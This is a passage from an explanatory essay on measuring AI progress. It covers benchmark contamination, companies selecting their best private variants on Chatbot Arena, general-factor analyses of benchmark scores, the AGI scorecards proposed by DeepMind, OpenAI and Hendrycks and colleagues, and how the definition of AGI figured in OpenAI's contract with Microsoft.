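The team then trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to as much as 88%, but it stayed at around 28% on a different set of detective puzzles. Someone who checked only for memorized answers would have mistaken the gain on MuSR for real progress in reasoning.

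The comparison isn't perfect, because 28% is close to what guessing would give on the detective puzzles, which may have been too hard to show a small improvement. Training on near copies of MBPP raised the score on another programming test from 55% to 67%, so training on near copies sometimes does teach a more general skill. When Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic number of near copies, about four of each question per 10,000 training examples, scores on the unseen MuSR questions were still 10 to 11 points higher than without the copies. They conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow.

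### Choosing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has no fixed questions. Visitors type any request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into Elo-style ratings. Memorized answers help little there, but a company can still raise its rating by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

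In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A version can rank first because it is better, because it suits the way users vote there, or by luck.

Luck alone can raise a score. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of one model, and chance typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A model with a real 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes, but 20 points can move a model up several places when the ratings are close together. In a real test, two identical copies of a Cohere model were rated 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

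LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both ratings can publish the luckier one. LMArena also said that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, if there was capacity. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, thought that only some companies knew this.

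Private testing can also make progress look more dramatic than it is. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day, which could easily look like three breakthroughs. Singh and colleagues doubt that one company could top the list twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

Companies can also train models specifically to win votes on Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 tuned to human preferences, as the organizer acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

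The organizer, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. It says its April 2026 policy requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. This should prevent another case like Llama 4, but a company can still benefit from entering several models and choosing the one with the luckiest score. Removing that advantage would require a new rating based only on votes cast after the choice.

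### Looking for a general factor

All these checks examine one benchmark at a time. Another approach is to ask whether a model has improved across many tests at once, including tests nobody trained it for. It comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a shared **general factor** behind the scores. For AI models, the simplest version is

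score = m + λ × g + e

Here g is the model's general ability, and λ is how strongly the test score depends on g. The starting level m is the score of a model whose g is zero. The remainder, e, covers everything specific to that model and test, such as special training, memorized questions and luck.

Suppose that three models take four tests, and that the developer of Model C trained it heavily for the first two:

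| | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Unfamiliar puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Model C, if its gain were general | 80 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 65 |

Every score rose from A to B. Setting g to 0 for A and 10 for B makes λ 2 for mathematics and programming and 1 for law and the puzzles. C's scores in mathematics and programming suggest a g of 20, which predicts scores of 70 in law and 40 on the puzzles. C scored only 60 and 30, the same as B. Its average was 10 points higher than B's, but there is no sign that its general ability improved.

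Researchers usually measure the general factor with **principal component analysis**. They put the tests on a common scale, then find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In this example, the first component accounts for 93% of the variation, even though C's entire advantage over B is specialized. A strong general factor across a group of models therefore doesn't prove that the latest gain is general. To judge that, researchers have to check whether scores on the untrained tests rose as much as predicted.

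### What the analyses found

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on two benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. But some of these benchmarks include models released years apart. GPT-2 does worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so including both makes any two tests seem closely related.

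In its 2025 analysis of its index data, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that one large component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models. GPT-5 was at the other end.

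*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. Much of the difference is probably because those benchmarks were all written questions or short programming problems, while Epoch AI's also covered video, games and computer use. For comparison, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests.

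When Krakauer divided the models by period, the general factor's share of the variation peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The fall is only suggestive evidence that reasoning training improved some abilities much more than others, because the last group had only four models. With so few models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common.

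The number of factors also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors behind language models' scores with another from the same year that found only one. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without being told what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests, so a safety dimension was to be expected, and Ai2 says a different selection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. None of the models was released after March 2025.

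The method seems more useful for checking construct validity. BBQ, commonly grouped with safety tests, is meant to detect reliance on social stereotypes. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by making the model better at following a story, without making it less prejudiced.

### Shared ability or shared priorities

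The main objection to this approach is that benchmark scores could rise together because companies work on all the benchmarks. In the Claudiness article, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

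Training an AI system on one task sometimes improves its performance on others and sometimes doesn't. AlphaGo's skill at Go was no use for anything else, while early language models beat specialized programs at many tasks just by learning to predict text. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect, which is slight evidence that skills transfer poorly. Heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests this, but companies might buy such data even if skills transferred well.

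Progress could be fast and broad in either world. In the contingent world, though, it would depend on continued spending, and a model would remain weak at any skill nobody had paid to improve. Such a model might eventually meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter by gaining one skill at a time, but it would do worse by Chollet's definition of intelligence.

An unusual test that no developer had prepared for could help decide between the two. If its scores closely followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that tests that the best models fail get more attention, which would make a collection of "unusual" tests look more independent of general ability than it is.

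### What makes a test informative

Fresh or hidden questions are the most obvious safeguard, but they don't stay hidden forever, because researchers usually have to send them to a company's computers to test its private model. Zhang and colleagues kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve in case the others leaked this way. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. OpenAI now favors private tests written by experienced software developers, since old software fixes and their tests weren't meant to be exam questions.

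How much a test differs from the training data matters as much as whether it is kept secret. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second, related benchmark beside the main one, on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the main score rises, the gain probably doesn't extend far beyond that benchmark. For claims about general ability, the second test should be quite different from anything the developer is known to train for.

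A human baseline shows how much of a model's failure comes from the test itself. In METR's study, reviewers approved 68% of human repairs. Without that baseline, the gap would have appeared to be 35 percentage points instead of 24, and readers would have blamed the models for some of the reviewers' strictness. The baseline should come from people who do the kind of work being tested, under conditions as close as possible to the model's.

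Publishing results for each question also helps. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that many developers give only a single accuracy figure, which makes it impossible to tell where a model is struggling or why it succeeds. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified only by looking at individual problems.

Developers should also disclose the number of attempts, their cost, and the harness, which changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points. Cost will matter more as tests get longer. In MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models work alone for up to weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model had scored 56% by July. Two models could get that score with very different amounts of computing, and the cheaper one would be much more useful to a programmer.

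## Scorecards for general intelligence from DeepMind, OpenAI and others

A general factor summarizes whatever tests researchers happen to have, whereas the designers of a scorecard first decide what general intelligence includes and then grade a system on each part. Google DeepMind published schemes of this kind in 2023 and 2026, OpenAI described its own in 2024, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led a fourth in 2025. The same model can rate very differently under these schemes, partly because they differ so much in how they treat its weaknesses.

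### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). They modeled their scale on the standard levels for self-driving cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also describes the scale, including its top two levels.

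| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly's grammar checker | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
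| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish | None |

From level 2 up, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill being tested, such as people fluent in English for a test of English writing. Physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs it. They judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

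Morris and colleagues placed the language models of September 2023 at level 1, although the models were already competent at short essays and simple programming. They were not yet competent at mathematics or at getting facts right. Other definitions of AGI correspond to different levels of the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, in effect set the threshold at level 1. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to level 4.

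The main weakness is that the paper doesn't include a list of tasks. Scientific American pointed out that it doesn't say which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human comparison group. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

A system must reach a level's threshold on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, the level depends on the system's median result. A system at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks and the 5th percentile on 40 others would then be a Virtuoso, but one at the 80th percentile on all 100 would only be Competent. Many people would call the second system more general. The requirement to learn new tasks would rule out the first system only if learning were one of the 40 tasks it does badly.

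According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper still rated AI as Emerging. The best models have improved a great deal since then. In mathematics they now solve problems that no human expert had been able to solve, which is level 5 performance on at least some tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41% on the Remote Labor Index can't be converted into a percentile without knowing how often a second freelancer would have matched the first, but it may not be far below the median. The best models would probably reach level 2 or higher on a list of well-specified computer tasks, but they might not if the list included many projects that last for months.

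### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its employees a different scale in July 2024, as Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, recounts from a Bloomberg report. It sorts AI by the kind of work it does:

| Stage | What the AI can do | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation | ChatGPT, since 2022 |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools | Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics |
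| 3 | Take actions as an agent | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |
| 4 | Help with invention | OpenAI's models proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics |
| 5 | Do the work of an organization | No comparable result |

OpenAI told its staff that it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, two months later.

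The stages have no pass marks, so it is hard to say when OpenAI completes one. An agent that succeeds at 46% of its tasks is clearly taking actions, but few managers would trust it with important work unsupervised. The order of the stages is also doubtful, because OpenAI's models produced major mathematical results while its agents were still failing about half of these short research tasks. Stage 4 therefore began before stage 3 was reliable. Goldman noticed that the scale did not use the term AGI, which left open whether OpenAI would claim it at stage 4, stage 5 or later.

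### Ten abilities, ten points each

The third scheme produces an actual score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing a century of mental tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%:

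| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tasks behind these numbers are often easy for people. In one test of memory storage, the model must recall a grocery list that the user mentioned on an earlier day. In a test of adaptation, it must sort a deck of cards by a hidden rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

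GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and another 12 come from handling images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do at all. That ability is useful, but it is a different kind of progress from better reasoning, and points for either count equally toward the total.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. People grade models by hand against a set of task descriptions rather than running an automatic test, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory when it had suitable software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

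Todd also doubts that a score of 100% would be enough, since some human abilities are hard to turn into a test. *a bad definition of agi*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that language models lack something most people have, which nobody has yet defined. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts a customer's hair exactly as requested and then remarks that it looks awful. This is a reasonable warning against treating the list as complete, but researchers can't test for an ability that nobody can describe.

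### How the rule for combining scores decides the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system with 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. The problem is easy to see with two invented systems and four abilities:

| Rule | Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 0 | Scores of 60, 60, 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
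| Median | 100 | 60 |
| Average | 75 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Minimum | 0 | 60 |

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, so one zero makes the result zero. The first system wins under the first two rules and loses under the others. An average suits abilities that can replace one another, such as knowing a fact and being able to look it up. The minimum suits abilities that every task needs, because strength in one can't make up for the lack of another.

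Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts most of these rules into one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. Fourati calculates M for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

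By this stricter measure GPT-5 is much further from AGI, but its score is more than three times GPT-4's, instead of about twice. Fourati prefers the measure partly because GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on the second version of the ARC puzzles. That match now looks like a coincidence, because a later OpenAI model scored above 95% on the same puzzles, and that result is little evidence of whether the model has overcome GPT-5's weakness in memory.

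A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with one millionth of full marks, which gives a mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% instead would give about 39%, so the 16% figure depends mostly on an arbitrary choice.

Whether an advance looks incremental can depend on the averaging rule. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of zero for memory storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean rises three points, from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 55%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

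### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In March 2026 DeepMind published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

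The evaluation has three steps:

1. Researchers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school.
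3. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentages, with their margins of error, form its cognitive profile.

A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in learning would average 91. Burnell and colleagues would say it has a significant cognitive weakness, because it falls below the human median in at least one faculty. They would describe a system above the median in all ten as likely to do well in many real situations. This is close to judging a system by its lowest score, and is much stricter about breadth than DeepMind's 2023 levels.

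The new standard demands less skill, though. The 2023 levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, while this sample is drawn from everyone with a high school education. A system could beat 90% of the sample at an accounting problem and still be worse than nearly every accountant.

Tools are the hardest practical issue. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. But companies increasingly sell a model together with its tools, and outsiders may not be able to separate the two. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give the people in the sample the same tools. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did.

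The paper profiles three imaginary systems but no real ones, because good tests for several faculties did not exist. To get them, DeepMind ran a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) asked for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000. Entries closed on April 16, and DeepMind scheduled the results for June 1.

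*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes one entry, a benchmark called Optimizer for the executive functions track. Entries like this supply material only for the first step. The human sample is likely to be the expensive part, since hundreds of people would have to spend hours on tasks for all ten faculties.

### Whether a jagged profile can be general

A jagged profile combines abilities far above the human level with others well below it. GPT-5's profile is jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strong abilities can hide weak ones. A model with a very large working memory can reread an entire project every time it answers, so it appears to remember the project. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

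One could reply that people use workarounds too. Someone with a poor memory may keep a diary, and employers rarely care whether a fact came from the diary or from memory. DeepMind's 2026 framework would allow the diary, as long as it was part of the system and the human sample had one too. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the model has the ability itself. The two groups could therefore disagree about a model with an excellent note-taking system even if they agreed on everything it could do.

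People can be intelligent despite a severe gap in one ability. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests but needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a system without long-term memory could be intelligent in an ordinary sense but unable to do most jobs by itself.

Unevenness within a single ability may cause more trouble in daily use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A cognitive profile would not show this, because it gives one number per faculty. Two systems that both score 80%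 for reasoning could be very different to work with if one always fails on the same recognizable kind of problem and the other fails unpredictably.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) proposes that models have gaps in their abilities because they learn mostly from the results of human thought, such as finished text, and some mental processes leave few traces in those results. A published proof, for instance, seldom mentions the approaches that the mathematician considered and rejected. Mineault and Griffiths suggest training models on richer data about the thinking itself. If they are right, training on more ordinary text would leave the same gaps.

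This is still a hypothesis, and reasoning models are partial evidence against it, since they learned to check their work from final answers alone. But the hypothesis may still hold for social judgment, where a program can't easily check the answers.

Hendrycks himself has argued that jaggedness makes AGI a poor target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before the ten-ability score, says that abilities will arrive at different times, so "there is no clear finish line". It recommends watching for three dangerous abilities instead: advanced cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A model could have all three and still fail a test of general intelligence because it can't remember earlier conversations.

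### Which gaps need a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the ten-ability score to ask how much research remained. Adam Khoja is one of the score's authors. The article divides advances into routine research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It sorts GPT-5's weaknesses as follows:

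| Weakness | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 70.8% on a spatial test, against 88.9% for people and 43.8% for GPT-4o | Routine |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at spotting impossible events in videos | Routine, probably |
| Spatial memory | 59.7% on a navigation test, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but below the average person | Routine |
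| Made-up facts | False answers to more than 30% of a set of very specific questions | Routine |
| Hearing and speed | Slow or unreliable with sound, images and computer use | Routine |
| Learning from experience over weeks | No appreciable ability | Standard breakthrough |

Nothing on the list required a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Scores rose 30 points in the 29 months up to GPT-5, and at that pace another 38 points would take until about September 2028, close to Khoja's first date.

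Routine work could close most of the gap in the total score. If GPT-5 got full marks for everything except memory storage, it would score 90%. If the overall score were instead the lowest score in any area, it would still be zero, and raising it would depend entirely on a breakthrough in memory storage. Whether the remaining path to AGI looks incremental therefore depends on how the scores are combined as well as on the research.

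The reasoning gap has since narrowed the most. Khoja and Hiscott blamed much of it on poor vision, because models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when someone described the puzzles in words. Leading models now solve nearly all of the ARC grid puzzles. On the ARC games, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists scores of 81% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the stricter Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 8% in that harness in July. But ARC encodes its colors as numbers, so these results are better evidence of reasoning than of vision.

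Evidence on vision and hearing is less direct. Scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which includes many design, video and sound projects. This suggests that models have become better at producing such work, but the index doesn't measure whether they perceive it as well as people do.

Long-term learning is still an unsolved problem. Models have recently improved with practice on Epoch AI's board game, but the gains are small and depend on the models' notes, so Hendrycks and colleagues would count much of this progress as another workaround.

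### What the companies' leaders say is missing

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, named memory as a key missing ability in August 2025, according to Khoja and Hiscott. Todd reports that in early 2026 Hassabis said AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Around that time he also said that one or two more major breakthroughs would probably be necessary. His view is similar to Khoja and Hiscott's, though he allows for perhaps one more breakthrough than they do.

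Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic about memory in August 2025. He thought ideas very close to existing ones, such as updating a model's weights while it works, might be enough. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that October that AGI was about a decade away. Neither the optimists nor Karpathy used the ten-ability score, so their dates may differ partly because they define AGI differently.

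Sam Altman has moved away from the term AGI. Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it in so many ways. He thought the continuing rise in ability mattered more than when a model crossed some line. The criticism is fair, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which would otherwise have to say whether it had reached its founding goal.

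### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

By early 2026 a growing number of people were saying online that the newest programming agents were AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested something similar, on the grounds that Claude could write code about as well as Anthropic's best engineers. That is a strong claim about one occupation, but showing general intelligence would require a further argument.

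Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is the essential property of AGI, and that language models have it because they can discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a task from a few examples. On this view, those models were already AGIs, and later models are better ones. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable. This objection was much stronger in 2023, when models often failed at school mathematics, than it is now.

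Todd made the opposing case when GPT-5.4 was current. AI systems were still worse than almost everyone at some ordinary tasks, such as hiring and supervising someone to redecorate a bathroom, navigating a website, or running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat them. He rejected comparisons with a randomly chosen person because employers hire people trained for the job. He also considered the argument that models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. He replied that some of the gaps looked like missing skills, and that if the necessary software hasn't been built, AGI hasn't been achieved yet.

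Later results have weakened parts of both positions. Better software mattered a great deal for Astra on the ARC games, but even the best model still fails more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Much of the dispute is about where to draw the line. AGI has existed for years under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but it doesn't exist yet under the one in OpenAI's charter, since no system outperforms people at most valuable work. The narrower disagreement about learning from long experience is factual, and better tests could settle it. Todd would rather replace the term "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming or all of its research.

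### AGI as a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The definition of AGI once had direct financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's licenses covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI could therefore gain if the board declared AGI early, while Microsoft could gain if it waited. Goldman pointed out that the board of 2024 had very different members from the one that removed Altman for a few days in November 2023, so the decision might have depended on who was on the board at the time.

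The companies also reportedly considered defining AGI financially, as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. A court or an accountant could apply this definition, unlike most others. But Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI's board, would have the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. Some terms still depended on the panel. For example, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

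A further amendment in April 2026 removed that condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total.
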